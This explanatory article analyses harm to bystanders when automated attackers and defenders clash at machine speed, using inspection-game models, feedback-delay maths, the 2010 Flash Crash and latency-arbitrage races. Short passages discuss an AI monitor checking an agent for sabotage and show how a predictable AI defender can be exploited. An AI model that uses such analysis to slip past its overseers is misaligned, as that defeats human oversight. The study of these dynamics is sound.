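# Collateral damage when automated attackers and defenders fight at machine speed

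## Attackers, defenders and bystanders: the basic ideas

Automated attack and defence is a contest between programs built to take something, break something or get past a barrier and programs built to stop them. Spam software sends mail and a filter sorts it. Malicious code spreads through a company's network, and a security product cuts off the machines that look infected. An AI agent writes software while another AI model checks its actions for signs of sabotage. Both sides often act in fractions of a second, and the people who run the programs find out afterwards what happened. So do some bystanders, people outside the contest, such as someone whose legitimate email the filter threw away.

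The attacker is whoever gains by getting an action past the defence, and the defender is whoever would lose by it and tries to prevent it. Neither word implies blame, so a researcher who tests a bank's security with the bank's permission is also an attacker. A bystander is any other person or system that the contest harms. Bystanders are often harmed by false positives, which are harmless actions, messages or users that a defence treats as attacks. An overseer is a defending system that checks another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. It is usually an AI model or a simpler classifier.

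A contest runs at machine speed when action and reaction follow each other too fast for a person to intervene between them. The threshold depends on how quickly someone can notice, decide and act, so it is not a fixed number of milliseconds. Competition pushes contests to this speed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that competing trading programs have to act much faster than their human overseers, which leaves people less able to react when something goes wrong.

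Some of the best-documented problems at machine speed have occurred in financial trading, but trading is only partly a contest between attackers and defenders. A firm that rushes to trade against a rival's out-of-date price is attacking in the sense used here, and the rival that rushes to withdraw the price is defending. A pension fund that sells shares to pay pensions is doing neither. Most trades have a willing party on each side, and a market can break down even if nobody attacks it.

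### Steady harm and cascades

An equilibrium is a state in which neither attacker nor defender gains by changing strategy alone. The definition covers only these two, so a stable contest can still hurt bystanders every day. Steady harm is damage that continues while the contest is stable. For example, a filter that loses a few legitimate messages in every thousand does steady harm, even if its operators have made no mistake.

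A cascade is a chain in which each automated reaction triggers further reactions in the same direction. For example, selling lowers a price, which triggers more programs to sell and lowers the price further. Hammond and colleagues' main illustration is the US share crash of 6 May 2010, when the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

A pause can break a cascade, because each reaction depends on the one before it, but it does little against steady harm. The contest resumes where it stopped unless somebody uses the time to change what the two sides stand to gain or lose. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops one system or firm from acting and does not need that system's cooperation. A hard limit is a cap on actions or losses that ordinary code enforces from outside the AI model, so it works whatever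 the model outputs.

### An inspection game

A small model called the inspection game gives a first estimate of how much steady harm to expect. It grew out of arms control work in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002), and has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

The attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender chooses whether to check, without seeing the other's choice. The attacker gains g if it attacks and the defender doesn't check, loses p if it attacks and the defender checks, and gains nothing if it doesn't attack. The defender loses c by checking and r if an attack gets through. The calculations below use g = 1, p = 4, c = 1 and r = 20, and assume for now that a check always catches an attack.

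| | Defender checks | Defender does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker −4, defender −1 | Attacker +1, defender −20 |
| No attack | Attacker 0, defender −1 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium here. If the defender always checks, nobody attacks and the checks are wasted, but if the defender never checks, attacking is always worthwhile, and so checking becomes worthwhile too. Each side therefore has to choose at random, and the remaining problem is to find the probabilities.

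Suppose the defender checks with probability q. An attack then earns (1 − q)·g − q·p on average. If that is positive, everyone attacks; if it is negative, nobody does. The balance lies where it equals zero:

q = g/(g + p)

With g = 1 and p = 4, the defender checks one action in five, so q = 0.2.

The contest also harms bystanders. Suppose a check wrongly stops 1% of the harmless actions it examines. Out of every million harmless actions, the defender checks 200,000 and wrongly stops 2,000. The harm continues at this rate for as long as the equilibrium lasts.

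The attacker's stakes determine this figure. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the defender needs to check only one action in ten, and wrongful stops fall to 1,000. If the prize for a successful attack rises from 1 to 4 while the penalty stays at 4, the defender checks half of all actions, and bystanders suffer 5,000 wrongful stops though their own behavior has not changed.

Poor detection has a similar effect. If a check catches only half of the attacks it examines, the defender must check twice as often to deter them, and wrongful stops double to 4,000. If it catches fewer than one in five, even checking everything will not deter the attacker. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds a similar threshold in a fuller game between hackers and a firm. Below a critical detection rate, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs, the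 firm is worse off with the detection system than without it.

The defender's costs and savings determine the attack rate. Let a be the share of actions that are attacks. A check costs c = 1 and saves r = 20 if the action is an attack, so it saves 20·a on average. The defender is therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when a = c/r, which is 5%. Below that rate, a check costs more than it saves on average.

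It seems natural to make the defender pay for wrongful stops. Suppose each one costs the defender 100, in fines or compensation. With a 1% false-positive rate, a check on a harmless action now carries an extra expected cost of 1. The defender is indifferent when

20·a = 1 + (1 − a)·1

which gives a = 2/21, or about 9.5%. The checking rate q stays at 0.2, because nothing about the attacker's gains and losses has changed. So the charge almost doubles the rate of attacks and leaves bystanders with the same 2,000 wrongful stops per million harmless actions, though perhaps with some compensation. The charge makes the defender less willing to check, attackers take advantage, and attacks become more common until checking is worth its new price.

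This is a property of the simple model, and nobody should take it as a law about fines. The same logic gives a well-known paradox about crime, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out in full: a harsher penalty reduces policing and leaves the crime rate where it was. (Their criminal keeps the gain and then pays the penalty, so their checking rate is g/p, but the argument is the same.)

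An important assumption here is that neither side moves first. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describe a family of models in which the defender announces the odds of its random checks and the attacker responds to them. Los Angeles International Airport used one of these models. In the example above, a defender who credibly promises to check 21% of actions makes every attack a losing bet, with or without fines. The attacks stop, but the defender has to keep checking or they would return. Every stop is then wrongful, and bystanders still suffer 2,100 of them per million harmless actions.

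The model also assumes that both sides pick the right odds, and people often don't. Experiments have tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Making one of a player's own prizes much larger should leave that player's equilibrium odds at fifty-fifty, for the same reason that fining the defender doesn't change q. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of human players chose the side with the large prize. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran the same game with six current language models. When the models had time to reason and the prize was at its largest, they chose that side in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium odds correctly and then argued for one option anyway.

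A defender who behaves like these players would react to a fine by checking less. Bystanders would then gain something, at least for a while, and attackers would gain more. The model's prediction that attacks will rise therefore looks more reliable than its prediction that the rate of checks will stay the same.

Predictability is itself a weakness in an AI defender. Foster gave the models a random-number tool, and two of the six became about as hard to exploit as an equilibrium player. The other four did not always use the tool or did not choose the right odds, so a well-informed opponent could still earn roughly 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against them. Stronger models do better. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a test of strategic reasoning, the frontier models broke even against exact equilibrium play across 27 games. At the points in those games where good play requires randomness,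 a perfect opponent could take about 0.02 chips per deal from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 from the weaker models. An AI defender that plays the right odds looks feasible, but a buyer shouldn't assume that any given model will do so.

### Gain and delay

An equilibrium is a state in which a contest can settle. Whether it does depends on how strongly each side reacts, which engineers call gain, and on how old each side's information is.

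Take some quantity that is off target by x: a price that is too high, say, or a filter that is too strict. At each step a program corrects it by k times the error that it sees:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero whenever k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1 it vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, but by less than the one before.

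Now let the program act on the previous step's value:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

This version settles only if k lies between 0 and 1. The table shows both versions with k = 1.2, after an error of 100 appears at step 0.

| Step | Correction acts on current value | Correction acts on previous value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −116 |
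| 5 | −0.03 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 191 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 129 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −101 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −255 |

The trouble in the right-hand column starts at step 3. By step 2 the error has changed sign, to −20, but the program is still using the 100 from step 1, so it subtracts another 120 and drives the error to −140. Every correction after that also comes too late, and the swings grow by about 10% a step. The program is no more aggressive than the one in the left-hand column and aims just as well.

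The longer the delay, the gentler the correction must be. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) worked out the limit in *At Stability's Edge* for a different problem, training neural networks on many computers whose updates arrive late. With a delay of τ steps, the correction settles only if k is below 2·sin(π/(4τ + 2)). That limit is 2 with no delay and 1 with a delay of one step, as above, then 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten. In their test on an image classifier, the largest workable correction was roughly inversely proportional to the delay.

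The formula also suggests why a human supervisor has trouble at machine speed. If a contest takes a step every millisecond and a person needs ten seconds to respond, the delay is 10,000 steps, and the person can safely correct less than 0.02% of the error per step. That may be enough to correct a slow drift, but it is no use against a swing that is over within a second.

A cascade can occur without overshoot or delay. If each reaction increases the error by a fifth instead of reducing it, an error of 100 grows to 120, 144, 173 and so on. In practice the growth always reaches a limit, such as when sellers run out of shares or a filter has nothing left to block. The equations describe how a swing or a cascade starts, but the damage depends on where it reaches its limit.

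### Opponents that learn

In these equations k never changes, but attackers and defenders that learn keep changing their own rules, and each change alters the problem the other side is trying to solve. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat the strategies as quantities that change over time, and ask where they end up. The strategies may settle, cycle repeatedly through the same states, or behave chaotically, meaning that they move unpredictably and a tiny difference at the start grows until it changes the whole course of events. One of their examples is Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. A single program using it will find the best strategy under fairly mild conditions, but several using it against each other may cycle instead.

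In the inspection game, defenders cut back on checking when attacks are rare, because checking is then a waste. Attacking then becomes worthwhile and more common, so defenders check more, which drives attacks down again. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, where people copy whoever is doing better, the rates of attacking and checking circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it, though their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Because checking rises and falls, wrongful stops of bystanders would come in waves.

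In a finite population, the cycle eventually ends because one behaviour dies out by chance and nobody is left to copy it. The claim that penalties make no difference therefore fails when players are not perfectly rational and the population is finite. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually died out when the penalty was very high and, surprisingly, also when it was barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to survive when the penalty was between these extremes.

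Speed of learning has much the same effect as gain. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) analysed every game with two players and two choices each, under a broad family of learning rules, in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*. In games like the inspection game, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, players who adapted quickly to each other's moves often fell into cycles or a mild form of chaos. Players who responded weakly settled, though sometimes far from the equilibrium.

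Cycles are easier to manage than chaos. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample showing that learning need not lead to equilibrium, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats stable cycles as a halfway case between settling and chaos that people can still interpret. But larger contests seem to tend towards chaos. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, contrast noughts and crosses, where children soon find the equilibrium and lose interest, with chess, where nobody knows it. In complicated games, the learners' strategies keep shifting as each tries to outdo the other. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that as the number of players grows, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks towards nothing. This result is a reason to expect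 trouble in real contests, but it is weaker than a forecast because the games studied had random payoffs, which real contests do not.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe on their own can form an unsafe system, but they also say that many of the threats they describe are not yet widely observed.

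Some related evidence has since come from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), in which committees of five language models debated policy questions for 20 rounds. The researchers removed all randomness, so that an exact rerun gave an identical debate, and then reworded the question without changing its meaning. The debates diverged, and the committee often reached a different decision. Committees built on commercial models also diverged when the researchers reran the same question. In one scenario, the gap between runs grew by about 2% a round for the most stable design and about 10% for a mixture of models. Giving the models a shorter memory of earlier arguments reduced the divergence, which suggests that feedback is part of the cause.

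The researchers do not claim to have proved chaos, and a follow-up narrows the finding further. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged a model's internal state at moments when two words were almost equally likely to come next. They followed 15 debates in which such a nudge had changed the text. All 15 continued with different wording, but only three ended in a different decision. They also did not show that committees are more fragile than a single model working alone. The committee members were not opponents and did not learn from one debate to the next, so the experiments do not show how AI attackers and defenders would behave if each kept adapting to the other.

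## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and then recovered most of the loss within ten. The crash did not depend on programs that learn. As far as the trading records show, the fastest programs in the market followed the same pattern that afternoon as on the days before. Many of the people who lost money weren't watching the market. They had left standing orders with brokers, and the orders went through at terrible prices.

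### Orders and traders

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures. A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed today. The E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that gains on the contracts offset losses on the shares. The E-mini trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago.

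The exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best offers in the book. Even a large market order barely moves the price when the book is full, but a small one can move it a long way when the book is nearly empty.

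A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Someone who holds a share worth $40 might set the level at $36 to limit the loss. At $36 the order usually becomes a market order, so the share sells at whatever price is available, which may be far below $36. If many investors choose similar levels, one sale can trigger the next.

Market makers buy from people who want to sell now, sell to people who want to buy now, and earn the small difference between the two prices. They try not to hold much at any time. High-frequency traders do something similar with much faster programs. In the E-mini, neither group had any duty to keep trading when conditions turned bad. In the most detailed study of these traders, *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000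 accounts. They classed 16 of those accounts as high-frequency traders. On the three earlier days, these 16 did about a third of all the trading.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

The day began with worries that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:00 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 1.5%. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later described the decline up to about 2:40 as significant but not extraordinary.

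At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A person with that much to sell would probably have slowed down as the price dropped. High volume is also a poor guide to how many people want to buy.

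The first buyers were high-frequency traders, market makers, arbitrageurs and some long-term investors. The high-frequency traders were not going to keep what they bought. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, roughly 5% of what the fund company wanted to sell, on any of the four days in Kirilenko and colleagues' records. Shortly before the low point, while they were selling about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, the price fell considerably further.

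The arbitrageurs could absorb more selling because they passed the pressure on to other markets. SPY is the largest exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500, and its shares trade like those of a company. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a trader can buy the E-mini, sell SPY or the individual shares, and keep the difference. This keeps prices in the two markets together, but it also spreads a fall in one directly to the other. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%.

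Trading was meanwhile becoming frantic. In those minutes the high-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total, according to the regulators' final report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That volume fed back into the selling program. Suppose that other business runs at B contracts a minute, and that fast traders resell each contract from the program m times. If the program sells s(t) contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

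s(t+1) = 0.09·(B + (1 + m)·s(t))

With no reselling, the rate settles at about 10% of B. With five resales per contract, it settles at about 20% of B, so the program sells twice as fast even though nobody new wants to buy. With more than about ten resales, the rate never settles, and sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. These resale counts are only illustrations, but Kyle describes the same effect in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the research. He argues that the explosion in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

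The best-known burst came between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. In those 14 seconds high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of all trading. They traded over 27,000 contracts, worth about $1.4 billion, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, worth about $10 million. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, because the traders were quickly passing the same contracts back and forth. Anyone who judged the market by its volume would have thought it was full of buyers. This burst came too late to speed up the selling program much before trading stopped, so most of any acceleration must have come from trading in the minutes before it.

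By 2:45:28 the E-mini's order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group testified that month that several traders then sold a total of 1,100 contracts, and the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. It said the gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points.

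### The five-second pause

At that moment a circuit breaker, which CME Group calls Stop Logic, stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Before stop-loss orders execute, the exchange's software checks whether they would trigger a chain of further orders and move the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. If so, the software halts trading before the chain can start.

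During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no order could execute. Trading then restarted with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price, like the one that opened each trading day. The halt began when the E-mini was at its low for the day (IFM, 2011), which was 1,056 points. The price was back to 1,096 by 2:50 and had reached 1,118 by 2:53.

The regulators' explanation is that selling pressure eased during the pause and buying interest grew. This is plausible because the auction brought buyers and sellers together at once, when each sale would otherwise have hit a nearly empty order book. The halt also interrupted the rapid reselling among high-frequency traders. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so most of the new buying presumably came from other programs or from people who had already decided to buy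 if the price fell far enough.

The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it kept selling as the price rose, finishing the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. This is good evidence that the size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself, since the market could absorb the contracts once enough buyers were present.

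The crash is weaker evidence that the pause brought the buyers back. The price had already fallen to a level that many investors must have found attractive, and it might have recovered at about the same time without a halt. The timing is striking and the mechanism makes sense, but this is one event with nothing to compare it to. The halts that regulators introduced afterwards provide more cases.

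### Shares after the pause

The pause applied only to futures. Shares kept trading, and many had not yet reached their lowest prices. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, reached its low at 2:47:15, about 36% below its price at 2:40. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent, while a few shares traded at $100,000.

One reason is that many trading firms had their own circuit breakers. Their software stopped trading when prices moved unusually fast, so that staff could check whether the data were correct, and some firms then traded less or withdrew. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but unlike a halt by the exchange, which stops buying and selling together, one firm's pause removes its offers to buy while everyone else's orders to sell continue to execute.

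The evidence on how many firms withdrew is mixed. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the ten largest suppliers of buy and sell offers on each exchange, taken together, supplied more as volume rose after 2:40 p.m. These totals could hide large differences between firms, and they don't include the prices offered. The regulators also heard that some large firms did withdraw.

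When the ordinary offers were gone, market orders reached the stub quotes, which market makers had posted at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote both buying and selling prices. Nobody expected these quotes to execute. Brokers who normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings made matters worse by sending most of those orders to the exchanges.

### Investors on the wrong side

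About 86% of the securities that traded that afternoon never fell 10% or more below their 2:40 price. The damage was concentrated in the rest, where roughly 102,000 trades took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 10% below the 2:40 level. Many of the most extreme trades came from ordinary investors' orders, including stop-loss orders.

The exchanges already had rules for cancelling trades that were clearly mistakes. They had revised them only seven months before the crash, partly to reduce uncertainty about which trades would stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. When only one share was mispriced, exchanges typically cancelled trades 10 to 20% away from the normal price. After the crash they agreed on 60% instead, a threshold that nobody trading that afternoon could have known.

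They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, 227 of them ETFs. The shares in these trades were worth $212 million at 2:40 prices. The figures below, from the regulators' preliminary report, show the cutoff for cancellation. They omit trades with an incorrect time stamp, so the cancelled trades add up to less than 20,761.

| Price compared with 2:40 | Trades from 2:40 to 3:00 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
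| 10–20% lower | 63,890 | Stood |
| 20–30% lower | 12,923 | Stood |
| 30–40% lower | 6,112 | Stood |
| 40–50% lower | 2,519 | Stood |
| 50–60% lower | 1,682 | Stood |
| 60–90% lower | 2,963 | Cancelled |
| 90–100% lower | 11,510 | Cancelled |

If a share was worth $40 at 2:40 and then sold for $15.90, the exchange cancelled the sale and the investor got the share back. If it sold for $16.10, the sale stood and the investor lost $23.90. Nothing about the orders or the market explains such different outcomes. A person who sold Procter & Gamble at its lowest price could not get the trade cancelled either, because its 36% fall was well short of the 60% limit.

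The trades in the first five rows raised about $656 million. At 2:40 prices, the same shares would have sold for roughly $110 million to $210 million more, depending on where in each band the trades fell. The buyers gained what the sellers gave up, so this difference was a transfer rather than a pure loss. It also overstates the harm from the breakdown itself, because the whole market was falling. Still, the cancellations seem to have left much of the damage in place.

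The cancellations also hurt some traders. Suppose a trader bought that $40 share at $15 and promptly resold it at $20. The exchange cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so the trader had sold a share it no longer owned. If it had to buy a replacement at $40, its expected $5 gain became a $20 loss. Traders who foresee this risk have a good reason not to buy in a crash, when the market needs buyers. CME Group cancelled no futures trades, so its traders didn't face this problem that day.

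Exchange records mark 42% of the cancelled trades, and 74% of those at five cents or less, as short sales, which are sales of shares that the seller has borrowed or must still obtain. Professional firms must have placed many of these orders, for themselves or for customers, so not everyone who sold at a penny was a small saver.

Only 300 of the 20,761 cancelled trades took place before 2:45. More than 16,000 took place in the next ten minutes, and the E-mini was recovering for most of that time. So the pause may well have stopped the cascade in futures, but it did not protect the investors whose orders reached the stub quotes.

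### The dispute over cause

The regulators' preliminary report found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a mistyped order. Their final report, of September 2010, described a large automated sale in a nervous market that already had few buyers. High-frequency traders bought, then sold, and arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said the crash had "no one culprit". Unlike the regulators, CME Group found no futures trading on its exchange that had contributed to the fall in shares, but as the exchange's owner it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

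Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They sorted the accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash, so that behaviour on the day could not affect who counted as a high-frequency trader. Then they measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

During the crash, as before it, high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. Market makers normally did the opposite, as textbook theory predicts, but their behaviour changed during the crash. In the minutes before the low, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders' holdings were far too small to cover this gap. Kyle concluded that their holdings were also too small to have caused the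 crash, though these traders made the fall worse by selling what they had bought earlier.

This finding does not clear the programs of blame, though some people have read it that way. A program can follow the same rule every day and do no damage until the market becomes thin, just as a fixed correction rule can be stable with fresh information and unstable with old. The researchers also say that their statistical test does not establish cause, since prices and holdings affect each other. Their study is not independent confirmation of the regulators' account, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

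Others blame the way share trading was split among many exchanges. When a share's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched it to a slower, partly manual mode to give buyers time to arrive. It did this for about 1,000 securities between 2:30 and 3:00. The other exchanges carried on at full speed, so orders from traders unwilling to wait could go to exchanges where few buyers were left. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange where most ETFs have their main listing, because it was responding too slowly. In a 2012 study that Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, the economist Ananth Madhavan found that trading was unusually fragmented in the ETFs that traded at stub-quote prices.

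This account persuasively explains some of the damage in shares, but the NYSE's slow mode cannot explain most of it. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE, and the NYSE had no trades to cancel. Brokers could also send orders directly to NYSE Arca, whatever the other two exchanges did. Fragmentation cannot have caused the fall in the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange.

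A further explanation emerged in April 2015, when the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. The main accusation was spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misread supply and demand. Shortly before the crash, Sarao's software had placed about $200 million of orders to sell E-minis, then replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC held him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between sell and buy orders. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

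Sarao is the one clear attacker in this case, and his targets were traders and programs that read the order book. His orders, worth $200 million, amounted to less than 5% of the fund company's sale. They could still have mattered, because spoofing works through what other traders see, and his orders were worth more than three times all the offers to buy that remained at 2:45:28. Kirilenko and colleagues cannot determine whether they did, because their records contain only completed trades, and spoofers intend to cancel their orders before they trade.

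The timing is evidence against Sarao being the main cause. By the authorities' own account, he had been manipulating the market since 2009, and it did not collapse on other days. A similar objection applies to the fund company, since it and other traders had made hedges of similar size before. But according to Kyle, this hedge was executed unusually fast for its size, after a day of falling prices had already emptied much of the order book.

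The evidence best supports a large, fast sale in a thin market as the main trigger for the fall in futures. High-frequency traders amplified the fall by selling and by creating volume that the fund company's program wrongly treated as a sign of demand. Spoofing may have made the market thinner, but nobody has shown how much difference it made. The worst prices in individual shares had further causes: firms that withdrew separately, stub quotes, and orders to sell at any price. These could have hurt investors after almost any sudden fall, whoever started it.

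## Speed races on stock exchanges: a stable contest that costs investors

Crashes like the one of 6 May 2010 are rare. On an ordinary day, fast trading firms race each other tens of thousands of times on a large stock exchange. Each race lasts less than a thousandth of a second, and the winner makes a couple of pounds on average. The races don't trigger circuit breakers because nothing breaks down. Anyone who trades shares helps to pay for the races, including pension funds that take no part in them.

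Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a program's response takes effect. When the E-mini future jumps in Chicago, for example, offers to trade SPY and many other funds and shares are out of date until somebody updates them. Every fast firm can see this, so the profit goes to whichever acts first.

### How a race works

Suppose a share is worth 100p, and a market maker offers to buy it at 99.5p and sell it at 100.5p. Then a related price moves, and the share is now worth 105p. For a moment the old offer to sell at 100.5p is still in the order book, and anyone who accepts it gains 4.5p. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other fast firms send orders to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping.

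The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If five firms, including the market maker, have the same equipment and see the news at the same time, chance decides whose message arrives first. The market maker cancels in time in one race out of five and loses 4.5p in each of the others. Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that in a race among N equally fast firms, the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

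A market maker can't know whether the next order will come from a sniper or a pension fund, so it has to offer both the same price. It recovers its losses through the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Let h be half the spread, which is what an investor pays on each trade. If the share's value jumps by J, and n investors trade between one jump and the next, the spread settles where

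n·h = J − h

The left side is the market maker's income from investors, and the right side is the sniper's prize. Solving for h gives h = J/(n + 1). With a jump of 5p and nine investor trades per jump, h is 0.5p, as in the example. With only four investor trades per jump, h doubles to 1p.

Investors pay for the whole prize, even though the market maker escapes one race in five, because the market maker could have been a sniper instead. Offering prices costs it 3.6p per jump on average, and it also gives up the 0.9p it could expect from sniping somebody else. It will offer prices only if investors pay it the 4.5p needed to cover both.

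### Why no firm stops alone

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) models the race as a contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. If five firms compete for prizes worth £100 million a year, together they spend £80 million in equilibrium. Each firm spends £16 million, wins a fifth of the prizes and keeps £4 million.

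If all five firms halved their spending, each would still win a fifth of the prizes and would keep £12 million. But a firm that then went back to spending £16 million would win a third of the prizes and keep about £17 million, so the cuts would not last. A firm that halved its spending alone would be worse off, winning only a ninth of the prizes and keeping about £3 million. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 review, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

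If new firms can enter, Budish argues, spending grows until it uses up the whole prize. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, and faster links soon made it obsolete. In Budish's data on price gaps between the E-mini and SPY, faster equipment cut the median gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per trade did not change, according to *Liquid speed* (2019).

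### Counting the losers

Races are hard to count because ordinary market data cover only completed trades and changes to the order book, so they omit attempts to snipe that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the records. They held about 2.2 billion messages and covered the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest UK-listed companies, on 43 trading days in 2015.

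The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a response to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500. The researchers found 537 races a day for an average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain this, because messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four such near-ties a day.

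The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the "wrong" firm won, because small variations inside the exchange's computers reversed the order of arrival. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for an average FTSE 100 share, yet accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume. The average prize was about £2, and it was less certain than in the example above, since about a fifth of races left the winner with a loss one second later.

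Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. They did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that snipers hit, so slower firms supplied much of the money. Firms trying to cancel their offers won only about one race in ten.

Firms that posted offers lost about 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on trades in races and earned about 0.2 on all other trades. Even the six fastest firms lost money in races on the offers they had posted. This is good evidence that ordinary trades subsidise the races, as the theory predicts.

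Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. At the second rate, an investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays 53p towards the races, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000. Aquilina and colleagues say households needn't worry about this when they plan their savings. The cost was also steady, staying between 0.31 and 0.54 basis points of all trading while the number of races varied from 48,000 to 144,000 a day.

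Applying the London rate to share trading worldwide in 2018 gives roughly $5 billion a year. Other definitions of a race give estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate does not account for differences between exchanges and excludes futures, currencies and bonds, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

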